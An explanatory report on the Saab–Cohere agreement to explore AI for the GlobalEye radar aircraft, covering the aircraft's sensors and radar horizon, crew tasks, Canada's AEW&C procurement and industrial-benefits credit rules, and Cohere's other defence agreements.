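# The Saab and Cohere agreement on AI for the GlobalEye surveillance aircraft

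## The agreement in brief and the aircraft it concerns

On 23 March 2026 the Swedish defence company Saab announced that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian artificial intelligence company, on using AI with GlobalEye, Saab's radar surveillance aircraft. The companies agreed to explore the idea, and neither placed an order with the other. Saab (2026) directly linked the agreement to its hopes of selling the aircraft to Canada.

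A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed statement of intent to work together, and it does not normally oblige anyone to buy or deliver anything. Cohere makes language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can read, summarise, answer questions and write. Its customers can use the models through a cloud provider or run them on their own computers. The second option, called on-premises deployment, sends no data to an outside service, and Saab and Cohere have it in mind for GlobalEye. This suits a military aircraft because its data is secret and an enemy may jam its connection to the ground.

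GlobalEye is an airborne early warning and control (AEW&C) aircraft. Aircraft of this type carry a long-range radar, and their crews detect distant targets and direct friendly forces, often fighter jets, in response. The best-known example is NATO's E-3A, or AWACS, a converted airliner with a large rotating disc on top.

### The jet and its sensors

Every GlobalEye starts as a Bombardier Global 6000 or 6500, a Canadian business jet that can stay in the air for more than twelve hours. In July 2023, Bombardier delivered the first airframe for Sweden from its Toronto plant to Saab's facility in Linköping (Jennings, *Bombardier delivers first Global 6000 for Swedish GlobalEye programme*, 2023). Two years later, Bombardier Defense (2025) announced a firm order from Saab for two of the newer 6500s.

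Saab's *GlobalEye, from vision to operation* describes extensive conversion work in Linköping. Engineers strengthen the airframe so that it can carry a radar antenna on the roof, change the wingtips to hold electronic warfare equipment, extend the tailfin, add more fins at the rear, and install extra power and cooling for the electronics. They also fit laser and radar warning receivers and countermeasure dispensers to help protect the aircraft from being shot down.

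The long box on the roof holds the ten-metre antenna of the main radar, the Erieye ER (Extended Range), which works in the S-band, between 2 and 4 gigahertz, according to Janes (2024). A radar sends out pulses of radio waves and times the echoes. The Erieye's antenna is fixed and consists of many small elements that transmit and receive. A computer steers the beam by shifting the timing between them. The radar can therefore concentrate its energy on one area or target, but it then covers everything else less well.

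Saab's *Why long-range airborne surveillance matters* claims a 70 per cent gain in detection range against stealthy aircraft. Saab attributes the gain to a large antenna and to gallium nitride, a material that withstands the heat of a stronger signal. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out again on its way back. To detect the same target 70 per cent further away, the transmitter, antenna and receiver together have to be about eight times better (1.7⁴ ≈ 8.4). Saab does not give the range it started from, so the figure is hard to check.

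The other sensors mostly help the crew work out what the main radar has found. A second radar under the fuselage, which Janes identifies as the Leonardo Seaspray 7500E, covers the sea through 360 degrees and can form a rough image of a ship from the ship's own movement. Janes identifies the camera as a Star SAFIRE 380-HD, a turret that films in both visible light and infrared. Signal-intelligence receivers pick up transmissions from other radars and electronics without emitting anything that could reveal the aircraft. Other receivers pick up the identity signals that ships and aircraft broadcast, and a military system sends out a challenge and waits for friendly aircraft to answer. These identification systems stop being useful if someone switches off a transponder or fakes one.

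The sensors feed the mission system, the computers, displays and software that combine their data and present it to the crew. Saab usually calls this the command and control system. Data links, satellite communications and voice radio carry the results to other aircraft, ships and headquarters. In *AEW&C for multi-domain superiority*, Saab already advertises AI and machine learning in the mission system for finding patterns in the data. Cohere specialises in text, so its models would add to that software rather than replace it.

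### Why the radar flies

Radio waves travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth is round. A target that is far enough away sits below the horizon, and no amount of transmitter power will bring it back up. The cure is height. For a radar at height h₁ and a target at height h₂, both in metres, the greatest distance in kilometres at which the two have a clear line between them is about

d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

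The formula follows from Pythagoras' theorem. At a height h above a sphere of radius R, the horizon is about √(2Rh) away. For the Earth, with a radius of 6,371 km, that is 3.57√h km, with h in metres. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, so they reach a bit further than they would in a vacuum. Engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger, which raises 3.57 to 4.12. The longest possible line between the radar and the target just grazes the Earth's surface, so the maximum range is the sum of their horizon distances.

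A GlobalEye at 35,000 feet is 10,668 m up. A missile or aircraft flying low, at 200 feet (61 m), comes into view at

4.12 × (103.3 + 7.8) ≈ 458 km

which is the figure in Saab's *GlobalEye AEW&C*, the company's product page. Saab sets it beside 152 km for a ground radar at 2,800 feet, and the formula reproduces that number too. The comparison rather flatters the ground radar, since 2,800 feet means a mountain top. Put the antenna on a 30-metre mast in flat country and the distance shrinks to about 55 km. Something flying at 900 km/h needs half an hour to cover 458 km and less than four minutes to cover 55.

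The distance at which a target appears also depends on the GlobalEye's own altitude. Saab elsewhere gives the operating height as about 30,000 feet. From there, the low target appears at about 426 km, some 30 km closer than from the greater height.

The range that people usually quote for the aircraft is 650 km, and the Canadian government has cited it too. On the product page it appears as "instrumented range", which normally means the distance out to which a radar is set up to process echoes. Run the formula backwards and a target at 650 km has to fly above roughly 3,000 m before a GlobalEye at 35,000 feet has a clear line to it. An airliner at cruising height qualifies easily. A cruise missile at 60 m does not, and it stays hidden for almost another 200 km. (Saab is a little careless with this number: Saab's *Innovation meeting a global need* equates 650 km with 300 nautical miles, which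 is really 556 km. The product page has the correct 350.)

These distances are geometric upper limits on how far any radar could detect a target from that height. The Erieye ER's actual detection range also depends on the target's size and shape, jamming, the weather and how much energy the crew has pointed in that direction. A small drone may well be above the horizon and still return too weak an echo for the radar to detect.

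### What the crew does

Bung Tidblom and Jansson (2021) studied this work for *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, written in collaboration with Saab. They interviewed operators and engineers, then watched operators run three missions in a simulator. The aircraft in the thesis has the same set of sensors as the GlobalEye.

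Five people typically sit at the GlobalEye's consoles. The surveillance operator manages the radar and identifies what it picks up. The fighter controller talks to fighter pilots and keeps them safe, and the mission crew commander deals with headquarters and is responsible for the whole mission. The other two handle other tasks as needed, such as operating the camera or the data links. The E-3A divides comparable work among more posts, including the radar technician and "passive controller" listed on NATO's fact sheet. Saab also offers to stream the GlobalEye's data to operators on the ground, so some of the team need not be on board. Those on board may fly for eleven hours, often with nobody to relieve them.

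Before the flight, the crew studies the mission brief, which might tell them to look out for aircraft from a certain country in a certain area. The surveillance operator uses the brief to mark areas on the map for the radar to search, works through a checklist and starts the sensors. If the aircraft needs to stay hidden, the main radar can stay off.

Software does most of the detection. It tries to separate real targets from hills, waves and birds, and shows each echo that passes as a dot, called a plot. It then joins plots that seem to come from one object into a track, an icon with an estimated position, speed and course. The crew has to know how this can go wrong. The radar briefly loses its targets when the aircraft turns. It can also lose a target flying across its beam, because this kind of radar relies on the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when a target moves towards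 or away from it, and such a target shows hardly any. The old track may then continue in a straight line while the target appears elsewhere as a new unknown. Over land, the software in the simulator did not turn plots into tracks automatically, so operators had trouble telling real targets from clutter.

Someone then has to classify each track as friend, neutral, suspect, hostile or still unknown. Operators in an air operations centre on the ground do most of this, but the crew takes over on some missions and could have to if the link fails. Bung Tidblom and Jansson found that many people consider it the hardest part of the surveillance operator's job. The operator compares a track's transponder signal, position, speed and direction with a mental picture of normal traffic. If something seems wrong, the operator looks up the height, origin, route so far and any electronic emissions, and checks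 these against the rules of engagement. If that isn't enough, the sensible thing is to wait or to ask the ground for more information. In practice, operators under time pressure often look only at the most important items, and a wrong label can have serious consequences.

Operators also miss things. In the second simulated mission, the researchers planted two abnormalities. The operators partly found one, and found the other only after a reminder to search in a specific area. The sample is tiny, and some of the operators were out of practice. Bung Tidblom and Jansson also note that operators pay less attention to a track once it has a label, so they can miss an aircraft that later starts to behave oddly.

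Reports pass from person to person. A fighter pilot who has looked at a suspect aircraft tells the fighter controller, who tells the mission crew commander, who tells the operations centre. Everyone uses standard phrases and repeats back what they hear. The fighter controller writes a lot down by hand, because speech is fast and easy to forget.

Directing fighters is the most intense part of the work. The controller describes the general situation to the pilot, then gives the target's height, location, speed, course and apparent intention. The controller also picks an approach, watches the fighter's fuel, and checks the actual positions of civil aircraft against their flight plans, since airliners leave their planned routes in bad weather. Communication starts by voice and moves to text messages as the details get more specific. With several fighters in the air, the workload can become unmanageable.

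The job involves a fair amount of language, even though the screen shows a map. People read briefs, checklists, flight plans and rules of engagement, compare them with what the sensors show, take notes and pass on reports. A language model might plausibly help with this work. It is much less useful for plots and tracks, which are streams of measurements that other software already handles.

The students had similar ideas a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. Two of their eight design concepts relied on software that would read the mission brief, one to suggest search areas and the other to flag odd behaviour. A third would transcribe what the fighter pilot said, so that the controller could scroll back through it or send a sentence to the commander. Operators liked the transcription idea, provided that it worked well. The concepts were drawings of screens, and nobody built the software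 behind them.

The operators disagreed about AI in general. One would have let it do all the work if it could, and another would have ignored its advice whenever he trusted his own judgement more. Another view was that companies develop AI mostly for show, to sell things. The operators came closest to agreeing that a human should have the final say on the label "hostile".

### Who flies it

Saab said its work with Cohere would serve all current and future GlobalEye operators. Only the United Arab Emirates currently has the aircraft in service. It signed the first contract in November 2015 and had received all five of its aircraft by September 2024.

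Sweden, the next customer, has ordered three, the last in June 2024, and expects to have all three in service by 2029, according to Jennings's *Sweden exercises option for third GlobalEye AEW&C aircraft*. Saab showed the first one in October 2026, and Evertiq's *Saab presenterar det första GlobalEye-flygplanet för Sverige* (2026) described it as entering a test phase ahead of its first flight. Delivery should follow in 2027. France ordered two aircraft in 2025, and in July 2026 a Middle Eastern country that Saab did not name ordered two more, for delivery in 2030. That brings firm orders to twelve aircraft, seven of which Saab has yet to deliver.

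Prices vary a good deal. Cavling (2026), in *Saabs flygande radar blir miljardmaskin*, puts the three Swedish aircraft at about 9.9 billion kronor, or 3.3 billion each. The unnamed buyer is paying 10.1 billion for two, according to Joint Forces News' *Saab Receives Middle East Order for GlobalEye* (2026). Such contracts can include very different amounts of training, spare parts and support, so the gap may have little to do with the aircraft themselves.

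Possible orders outnumber firm ones. Saab (2026) announced in July that NATO would open negotiations for up to ten aircraft, and in September Saab's *The Netherlands announces intention to procure GlobalEye* (2026) reported a Dutch letter of intent for one. Saab has said it can produce up to three aircraft a year, and Cavling reports that it plans to triple that rate. Canada, the customer Saab had in mind when it signed with Cohere, wants six. In September 2026 it signed a term sheet for them, which sets out the scope of a deal still to be negotiated. Saab's *Canada takes next step towards future GlobalEye capability* (2026) describes the term sheet as non-binding.

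## Canada's search for a radar aircraft and its rule on domestic spending

Canada has never owned an AEW&C aircraft. It sends crews to NATO's E-3A fleet in Germany and works with American E-3s in NORAD, the two countries' joint command for guarding North American airspace. In April 2024 the Government of Canada promised the air force its own fleet in a new defence policy, *Our North Strong and Free*.

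The Department of National Defence's project page, *Airborne Early Warning & Control*, lists six aircraft at one main base. They need a radar that covers both air and sea, sensors that pick up other people's transmissions, and room for a crew that can direct fighters and run a mission on its own. The project also has to pay for hangars, simulators, fuel storage and housing, since Canada is starting from nothing. The page lists the first delivery for 2037/38 and the last for 2040/41.

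Reporters usually give the budget as more than C$5 billion. The Department of National Defence's website lists the project in its "greater than $5 billion" bracket, which also includes the purchase of 88 F-35 fighters, so the radar aircraft could cost a good deal more than C$5 billion.

The 2024 policy set aside only C$307 million up to 2044. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report (2024) pointed out that this would not buy even one aircraft. Officials explained that the policy spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life instead of recording it when the bills arrive. Deliveries start in 2037, so most of that life falls after 2044.

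### The patrol aircraft Bombardier lost

Canada had already ordered 104 military aircraft in 18 months, by Aviation Week's count, none of them from Bombardier, the country's largest aircraft maker. Bombardier had fought hardest for a maritime patrol contract, but in November 2023 the government chose Boeing's P-8A Poseidon, a submarine-hunting version of the 737 airliner. The Department of National Defence's *Canada purchasing up to 16 P-8A Poseidon Multi Mission Aircraft* (2023) puts the cost of the whole project at C$10.4 billion.

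Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere to work with Saab on AI for military aircraft*, writes that a "Bombardier-Saab consortium" wanted this contract and that Ottawa picked the P-8A over the GlobalEye. That appears to be a mix-up. Bombardier's partner was the Canadian arm of General Dynamics, according to Bombardier Defense's *Canadian Multi-Mission Aircraft* and AIN's *Bombardier Loses Canadian Patrol Aircraft Bid to Boeing* (2023). The air force wanted an aircraft that could drop sonar buoys and torpedoes, which is not the GlobalEye's role. Saab had a patrol design called Swordfish, but Janes (2022) mentioned it only as a possible offer. The mix-up is understandable because Bombardier's proposal used the same Global 6500 jet as the GlobalEye.

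Hemmadi also writes that Ottawa was trying to keep Washington happy, and the aviation magazine Skies mentions a reported letter from the US ambassador urging ministers to buy the P-8A. The government gave a different reason. It wanted to replace its old patrol aircraft by 2030, and an official told Parliament that only Boeing, of the 23 companies that answered its request for information, had a finished military aircraft to sell. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Canadian Multi-Mission Aircraft Project* (2023) gives the same explanation for the lack of competition.

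Bombardier's chief executive, Eric Martel, told a parliamentary committee that his aircraft would be C$3 billion to C$4 billion cheaper than the P-8A, though *Skies* could not see how it would save that much. The committee still voted for a formal competition, but about three weeks later the government bought the P-8A.

Bombardier had lost largely because its aircraft did not exist yet. That objection was much weaker when Canada sought a radar aircraft, because the United Arab Emirates was already flying one built on a Bombardier jet.

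### Three aircraft and a trade war

Boeing's candidate was the E-7 Wedgetail, another version of the 737. Australia flies it and Britain has ordered it, so Canada would have shared training and spare parts with close allies. The US Air Force was also still spending on the E-7. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Buy Developmental E-7s With $2.4B Contract Modifications* reports new contracts in March 2026.

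The American company L3Harris offered the Aeris X, which uses the same Bombardier jet as the GlobalEye. South Korea chose it in October 2025 for a programme worth about US$2.26 billion, according to Shephard Media's *L3Harris begins work on South Korean AEW&C aircraft, eyes further international opportunities*. L3Harris soon told Canada that the Aeris X had beaten the GlobalEye and the E-7 there. The aircraft's weak point was its radar, which comes from the Israeli company Elta. Canada suspended military export permits to Israel in 2024, and Chomsky's *Canada weighs Saab, Boeing and L3Harris early warning aircraft* reports that some experts expected this to cause complications.

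L3Harris promised to convert the jets at Mirabel, near Montreal, and to train the crews in Canada. Its sales sheet, *Airborne Early Warning & Control (AEW&C)* (2026), forecasts 4,715 jobs. The forecast deserves some scepticism because more than 60 per cent of the jobs depend on selling aircraft to other countries, and the line for conversion work gives the sum of 450 and 990 as 1,035 instead of 1,440.

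The sheet lists the jet's price as C$78 million. Six would cost C$468 million, less than a tenth of C$5 billion. The radar, the conversion, the bases and the years of support make up the rest, so a Canadian factory can build the jet while most of the money goes elsewhere.

In its 2025 election platform, the governing Liberal Party promised to buy "Canadian-made airborne early warning and control aircraft". The promise put Boeing at a disadvantage but did little to favour either Saab or L3Harris over the other. That December, the Government of Canada (2025) ordered six Global 6500s for air transport. The order also did little to favour either company, but it meant that the air force would be flying the jet in any case.

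Trade tensions with the United States gave Saab more of an opening. The Canadian government began reviewing its F-35 purchase in March 2025, after President Trump launched a trade war, according to the Canadian Press report *Saab signs deal with Canadian AI firm Cohere on Global Eye jets* (rdnewsNOW, 2026). Saab's Gripen had come second to the F-35 in Canada's fighter competition, and Saab now said it could assemble Gripens in Canada. It was therefore trying to sell Ottawa two aircraft, both against American competitors. Justin Massie, a political scientist whom Chomsky quotes, saw the choice of radar aircraft as one between closer integration with the United States and stronger ties with Europe.

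L3Harris had the opposite interest because its Canadian division was in line to maintain the F-35. According to the sales sheet, buying fewer than 88 of the jets would hurt Canada's chances of servicing American F-35s as well.

Saab publicly offered Canada the GlobalEye in May 2025 (Saab, 2025). Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, later told The Logic that talks began at the Paris air show the following month and continued privately for months. Saab had been working on the sale for most of a year when it signed with Cohere in March 2026.

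### How the spending rule works

A foreign company that wins a large Canadian defence contract has to do business in Canada worth as much as the contract. Canada has had a rule of this kind since 1986 and adopted the current version, the Industrial and Technological Benefits (ITB) policy, in 2014. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's ITB model terms and conditions, a template that officials adapt to each purchase, show how the policy works in practice.

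Canada's rule on domestic spending applies before a contract is signed. In a competition, bidders submit an economic plan called a value proposition, which typically counts for about 10 per cent of the score. They generally have to name specific activities worth at least 30 per cent of the bid, according to a legal guide on Mondaq. When there is no competition, officials negotiate the terms with the supplier, as they have been doing with Saab since May 2026.

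The contract then requires the contractor to carry out activities, which officials call transactions, worth at least 100 per cent of the contract price. Usually at least 15 per cent must go to small and medium-sized businesses. Under the standard schedule, the contractor has to identify 60 per cent of the transactions within a year and all of them within three. Doing the work takes an average of more than 15 years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Industrial and Technological Benefits (ITB) Policy Annual Report* (2024).

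A direct transaction is work on the thing Canada is buying, such as fitting the radar to the jet. An indirect transaction can be something else entirely, as long as the technology is at least as advanced. Saab's own major suppliers can earn credit on its behalf. Two further conditions matter:

- **Causality.** The obligation, or the expectation of one, must have helped bring the activity about. If the company would probably have done it anyway, it does not count.
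- **Incrementality.** The work must be new. If a contractor makes an indirect purchase from a Canadian firm that it already uses, it normally gets credit only for what it spends above its average over the previous three years.

The words "expectation of one" matter for the Cohere agreement because Saab signed it before winning any contract. Saab's statement that the agreement was directly connected to the Canadian sale would help it show causality. Saab would still have to convince officials, and the work would have to fall within the period the contract sets.

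The credit for a purchase depends on its Canadian content, which is the price minus taxes, imported materials and labour, and other costs that do not qualify. If Saab bought C$10 million of software and C$4 million of that paid for staff and computing abroad, it would get C$6 million of credit. Multipliers raise the credit for some other kinds of spending, such as cash for university research, which counts five times.

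A contractor receives credit only after it has done the work. It reports once a year, and officials check its records before confirming the credit. A contractor that meets its obligation early and continues the work can bank the extra credit and use it to meet up to half of a later obligation, but cannot sell it to another company.

If a contractor is late in identifying transactions, it has 60 days to produce an acceptable plan. After that, Canada may hold back 10 per cent of each payment until the contractor catches up. At the end, Canada may demand 10 per cent of any shortfall in the overall obligation, or 20 per cent of a shortfall in the value proposition. A contractor that fell C$500 million short overall would owe C$50 million. The template also allows for letters of credit and, for serious failures, termination of the contract, but it caps the combined remedies at 10 per cent of the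 contract price. A contractor would therefore save money by paying the penalty instead of carrying out an activity that adds more than a tenth to its costs, leaving aside the damage to its chances of winning the next contract.

### What changed in 2026

In February 2026 the government published its first Defence Industrial Strategy, which Prime Minister Mark Carney summed up as "build, partner, buy" in his launch speech (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's first Defence Industrial Strategy*). Canada will turn to its own firms first where they have the ability. Where they can't do the job alone, it will work with allies who bring investment and share intellectual property. It will buy from abroad only if neither option works, and it will still want economic benefits in return.

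The GlobalEye, a Canadian jet carrying a Swedish radar, falls in the middle of that order, and the government later described it as an example of "partner". Carney also named artificial intelligence among the fields in which Canada was developing leadership. A month later, Saab had an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The timing may be a coincidence, but Saab had good reason to read the strategy closely.

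The law firm Gowling WLG noted that an annex to the strategy proposed changes to the ITB policy, so companies could see them before they took effect on 27 May 2026. The most generous is the Strategic Investment Transaction, which multiplies the credit for investments that create or expand industrial capacity in Canada. Cash for a factory or for research and development (R&D) earns credit worth five times the amount invested.

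Under the Canadian Company Boost, a contractor gets credit for 100 per cent Canadian content if a Canadian company does direct work with at least 70 per cent. The credit doubles if the company is a small or medium-sized business, which normally means no more than 250 full-time employees. Neither the contractor nor its major suppliers can get the boost by hiring their own subsidiaries.

Officials also set a 90-day standard for approving transactions and raised the policy's minimum threshold to C$25 million. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Industrial and Technological Benefits (ITB)* page lists extra credit for training. According to Digital Supercluster's *ITB Orientation Presentation* (2026), the policy is now about which capabilities the spending builds in Canada as well as the amount spent.

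### What a C$10 million pilot would be worth

Suppose, for illustration, that Canada signs a C$5 billion contract and Saab spends C$10 million on a pilot project with Cohere. Counted at face value, the pilot would cover 0.2 per cent of the C$5 billion obligation, but the credit rules can change that share considerably.

| What Saab does with the C$10 million | Credit | Share of C$5 billion |
|---|---|---|
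| Pays for a project it would have run anyway | Nothing | 0% |
| Buys services with 60% Canadian content | C$6 million | 0.12% |
| Buys direct work with at least 70% Canadian content (Canadian Company Boost) | C$10 million | 0.2% |
| Buys the same work from a small or medium-sized business | C$20 million | 0.4% |
| Invests in R&D that builds new capacity (Strategic Investment Transaction) | C$50 million | 1% |
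| Invests in R&D at a small business for at least five years (investment framework) | C$90 million | 1.8% |

The boost applies only to direct work, so Canada would have to include Cohere's software in the aircraft contract, because a separate experiment would count as indirect work.

To earn the fivefold credit, Saab would have to give Cohere a grant or buy a non-controlling stake in it, because ordinary fees for services and loans do not count as investments. The investment has to be worth at least C$5 million and serve one of the government's priority areas, which an AI investment probably would. Saab would receive half of the C$50 million in credit once officials had verified the investment, and the rest over the remaining years of the project. If the project fell through, Saab would have to replace it with other transactions worth the full C$50 million.

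The last row depends on Cohere's size. The investment framework, an older part of the policy, is meant for small firms. A company that has recently outgrown that category can still qualify for a few years if it and its affiliates have no more than 500 full-time employees in total.

Even the best of these results leaves more than 98 per cent of the obligation unmet. The six Bombardier jets would cover up to 9 per cent at L3Harris's price, and decades of maintenance could cover far more. If Saab wanted the Cohere agreement mainly for the credits, it would need to spend much more than C$10 million.

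### Whether the rule pays off

The Government of Canada's *Canada is strengthening defence, sovereignty, and industrial capacity through investments and partnerships* (2026) estimates that the ITB policy added more than C$5 billion to GDP in 2024 and supported over 40,400 jobs a year. More than 710 organisations received work, most of them small or medium-sized businesses. Almost half the value of the obligations was for direct work on defence purchases. A separate argument, based on security, is that a country that can repair and upgrade its own aircraft is less exposed if a supplier or foreign government stops cooperating.

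The economic figures are hard to interpret because some of the people in those 40,400 jobs would have found other work, and some of the business might have come to Canada anyway. The causality test is supposed to exclude such business, but officials have to judge what a company would otherwise have done, and they rely heavily on that company's own statement and certificate.

The strongest criticism comes from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, whose *Industrial and Technological Benefits* (2024) found that the department in charge could not show that the policy was meeting its objectives, and that nobody knew its specific benefits or full costs. Of 60 purchases above C$100 million, eight carried no obligation and two carried only a partial one. The auditor also found that negotiations over benefits delayed purchases and that contractors incurred extra costs managing their obligations.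 Canada presumably pays at least part of those costs through higher prices.

The auditor found that the department had not measured the policy's effects properly, so the audit does not show whether the policy makes or loses money. The audit also came before the 2026 changes. Faster approvals should remove some of the delay, but bigger multipliers make the headline number even less informative. Strategic investments can meet up to a quarter of an obligation. On a C$5 billion contract, that is C$1.25 billion of credit, which a contractor could earn with C$250 million in cash.

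There are similar caps for training and for investment in small firms. A contractor that reached all three caps at the main cash rates would get C$3.75 billion of credit for spending roughly C$640 million. Contractors are unlikely to come close to this, since their contracts also contain commitments to other kinds of work. The government can reasonably argue that it offers the multipliers to attract research that contractors would otherwise avoid. But with multipliers, "100 per cent of the contract value" refers to credit, and the amount of money that reaches Canadian companies may be much lower.

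The rule also rewards bidders for finding Canadian partners well before they know whether they will win a contract. *The art of the deal* (Penrose, 2026) describes two foreign shipbuilders signing partnerships across Canada as they competed to sell it submarines. One of the projects, a joint venture to build armoured vehicles, would go ahead only if the South Korean bidder, Hanwha Ocean, won. Cohere had signed agreements with both shipbuilders before it signed with Saab.

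## Cohere's agreements with defence bidders

Former Google researchers founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. The company sells language models to businesses and governments, and in August 2025 it launched North, a platform for building AI agents. An agent uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding documents, drafting a report from them and sending it for approval. *Cohere launches North for secure AI agent deployment* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a product for customers who worry about where their data goes, with strict access controls and a log of what the agents generate.

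Customers usually pay per user, and the price depends on which features they use. They include the Canadian companies Bell and RBC and the Saudi telecoms company STC, according to Hemmadi's *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department* (2026). By late 2025 Cohere had 450 employees, more than US$200 million in annual recurring revenue and a valuation of US$7 billion, according to BetaKit's *Cohere announces partnership with Thales Canada amid defence tech push*. (A year later Cohere claimed 300 customers, 20 times as many as before. That would mean only about 15 in late 2025, which is hard to square with a client list like this one, so it may be counting North's customers alone.)

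Cohere's size affects how much credit Saab could earn from a deal with it. With 450 employees, Cohere was already too big for Saab to earn the double credit for hiring small and medium-sized businesses. Its merger with the German company Aleph Alpha probably puts it over the investment framework's limit too.

### Why military customers want their own copy

A customer that chooses on-premises deployment gets a copy of the model and the software that runs it, and can install both on machines with no internet connection. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, that the company then has no remote access and cannot switch the model off.

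For a navy or an air force, the attraction includes protection from a foreign government ordering the provider to cut it off, as well as secrecy and resistance to jamming. Gomez had warned about such cutoffs for years. He has a commercial interest in making that argument, but in June 2026 the US government did move to restrict foreign access to Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic.

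Cohere sells what it calls "sovereign AI". Nolan points out that the term has no settled meaning. Some people use it for keeping data inside a country, and others for being able to train new models from scratch or for controlling the chips and data centres too. Cohere's offer clearly meets the first definition. Controlling the chips and data centres is much harder, and Gomez accepts that most countries will have to rely on allies for part of it. A Thales spokesperson said the technology would remain "Canadian-owned". That description is loose, because Cohere has a second headquarters in San Francisco and its investors include Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco as well as Canadian pension funds.

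### Federal money and federal contracts

Cohere had strong backing from the Canadian government before it signed anything with Saab. The biggest award was C$240 million for computing power, under an agreement running from March 2025 to 2049. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, the official record, lists it as a "partially conditionally repayable contribution", so Cohere may have to pay some of it back. The department wanted to attract a data centre company to Canada by giving it Cohere as a main customer, and the stated purpose does not mention defence.

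In August 2025 two federal ministers signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding with Cohere. They agreed to explore using its technology in the public service and to build up Canada's ability to export AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). In December 2025 Evan Solomon, the AI minister, told The Logic that the government's memorandums with AI companies "are leading toward contracts".

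Small contracts followed. Shared Services Canada, the government's IT department, paid C$339,000 in November 2025 to use Cohere's models in CanChat, an assistant for public servants. Shared Services Canada's *Contract Details* lists another C$1,356,000 contract, awarded without a competition in March 2026. The innovation department then bought a year of Cohere's North for up to 1,400 staff. CanadaBuys' *Cohere Inc. (North) for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* gives the price as C$965,790, or about C$690 per person if all 1,400 use it.

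Together these three contracts come to about C$2.7 million, roughly a ninetieth of the computing award. Documents obtained by The Logic for *Cohere had contract with Canadian cyber intelligence agency, documents reveal* show that Cohere also sold services to the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's cyber intelligence agency. The agency won't disclose the contract's value or what the work involved, citing national security.

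The innovation department, which administers the ITB policy, also gave Cohere the C$240 million and uses North in its own offices. A foreign arms company would almost certainly know this, and it makes Cohere a safe company to name in a bid, though it is not evidence that officials rate Cohere deals more favourably than others.

### Five agreements in six months

Between December 2025 and May 2026 Cohere announced agreements with five defence companies or groups.

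| Partner | Announced | Legal form | Stated tasks | Purchase behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thales Canada | 8 December 2025 | Partnership agreement | Support of navy ships, joint research | Support contracts Thales already held |
| TKMS | 13 January 2026 | Teaming agreement | Decision support, information management, training, secure interfaces | Up to 12 submarines |
| Hanwha Ocean and Hanwha Systems | 27 January 2026 | MOU | AI models for submarines and shipyards | The same submarines |
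| Saab | 23 March 2026 | MOU | AI for the GlobalEye | Six radar aircraft |
| Calian | 28 May 2026 | Collaboration agreement | Mission planning, decision support, training | None named |

The French company Thales had the least need to prove itself, because its Canadian arm already maintained more than 100 navy vessels. One of its contracts, from 2017, is worth C$800 million and could grow to C$5.2 billion. Thales still owed Canada about C$21.3 million of business under the ITB policy, and it told Hemmadi that the Cohere deal would count towards this (*Cohere signs deal with Thales to use its AI*, 2025). Neither company gave a price for the deal.

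Thales and Cohere described the work differently. Thales wrote mainly about "in-service support", which means keeping ships repaired and supplied. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, promised AI that would "analyze complex naval environments in real time". The navy's plans are closer to Thales's description, because it wants help scheduling maintenance, getting spare parts to the right place and training people to make repairs.

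That summer, Zhang told public servants about a customer that had considered putting a Cohere server on a ship. The server would read data from sensors that show which parts are wearing out, so the crew could ask about the ship's condition without sending anything ashore. Cohere was also hiring for a public-sector team in Toronto. The jobs were open only to Canadian citizens, and Cohere preferred candidates with top-secret clearance.

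The Thales deal has since led to work for the navy. WebWire's *Thales and Cohere Reach New Milestone*, a company release from October 2026, announces a task order under the contract for Arctic patrol and supply ships. Cohere's agents will automate some maintenance and logistics paperwork under human oversight. Thales calls this the first use of agentic AI in the navy's maintenance and support. The order went to Thales, and Cohere's share of the money is not public.

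Calian, a technology services company in Ottawa, was the last to reach an agreement with Cohere. It agreed to evaluate North for mission planning and military training, and to help small defence firms try it, but did not announce a purchase (Calian, 2026). In *Calian to work with Cohere on AI tools for defence* (2026), Hemmadi attributes the deal partly to Calian's wish to look innovative after a settlement with an activist investor, while Canada raises its defence spending.

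### Both sides of the submarine contest

Canada's submarine purchase is the best test of the value of such agreements, because Cohere signed with both finalists and Canada has since chosen one. Canada wanted up to 12 submarines, at a reported cost of C$60 billion. By August 2025 the only remaining bidders were TKMS, a German shipbuilder, and Hanwha Ocean of South Korea.

TKMS signed first, with a teaming agreement. Such an agreement usually commits two companies to bid together, with a subcontract to follow if they win. TKMS (2026) described this one more cautiously, as an agreement to "jointly explore" the use of AI. The full release, carried in ASDNews' *TKMS and Cohere Sign Teaming Agreement to Advance AI-Enabled Capabilities*, limits the work to research, prototypes and evaluation. The companies did not answer Hemmadi's questions about the terms. Hemmadi wrote in *Cohere joins TKMS bid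 to sell Canada submarine fleet* (2026) that TKMS was adding a partner "with which Ottawa is keen to work".

Thirteen days later, Zhang signed a memorandum with Hanwha in Toronto on developing models that handle text and other kinds of data, such as images, for use on submarines and in shipyards. Hanwha (2026) described it as a framework for assessing possible uses. Hanwha signed four other memorandums at the same event, including one with Algoma Steel that was firmer than Cohere's, which came with no sum of money. The Algoma memorandum was binding and worth up to US$250 million in support for a new steel mill and purchases of steel.

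Cohere signed one of five memorandums of understanding that Hanwha made with Canadian firms to improve its odds of winning a submarine project, according to The Korea Times. The newspaper's photograph of the Cohere signing shows the deputy minister of Canada's innovation department standing next to the executives.

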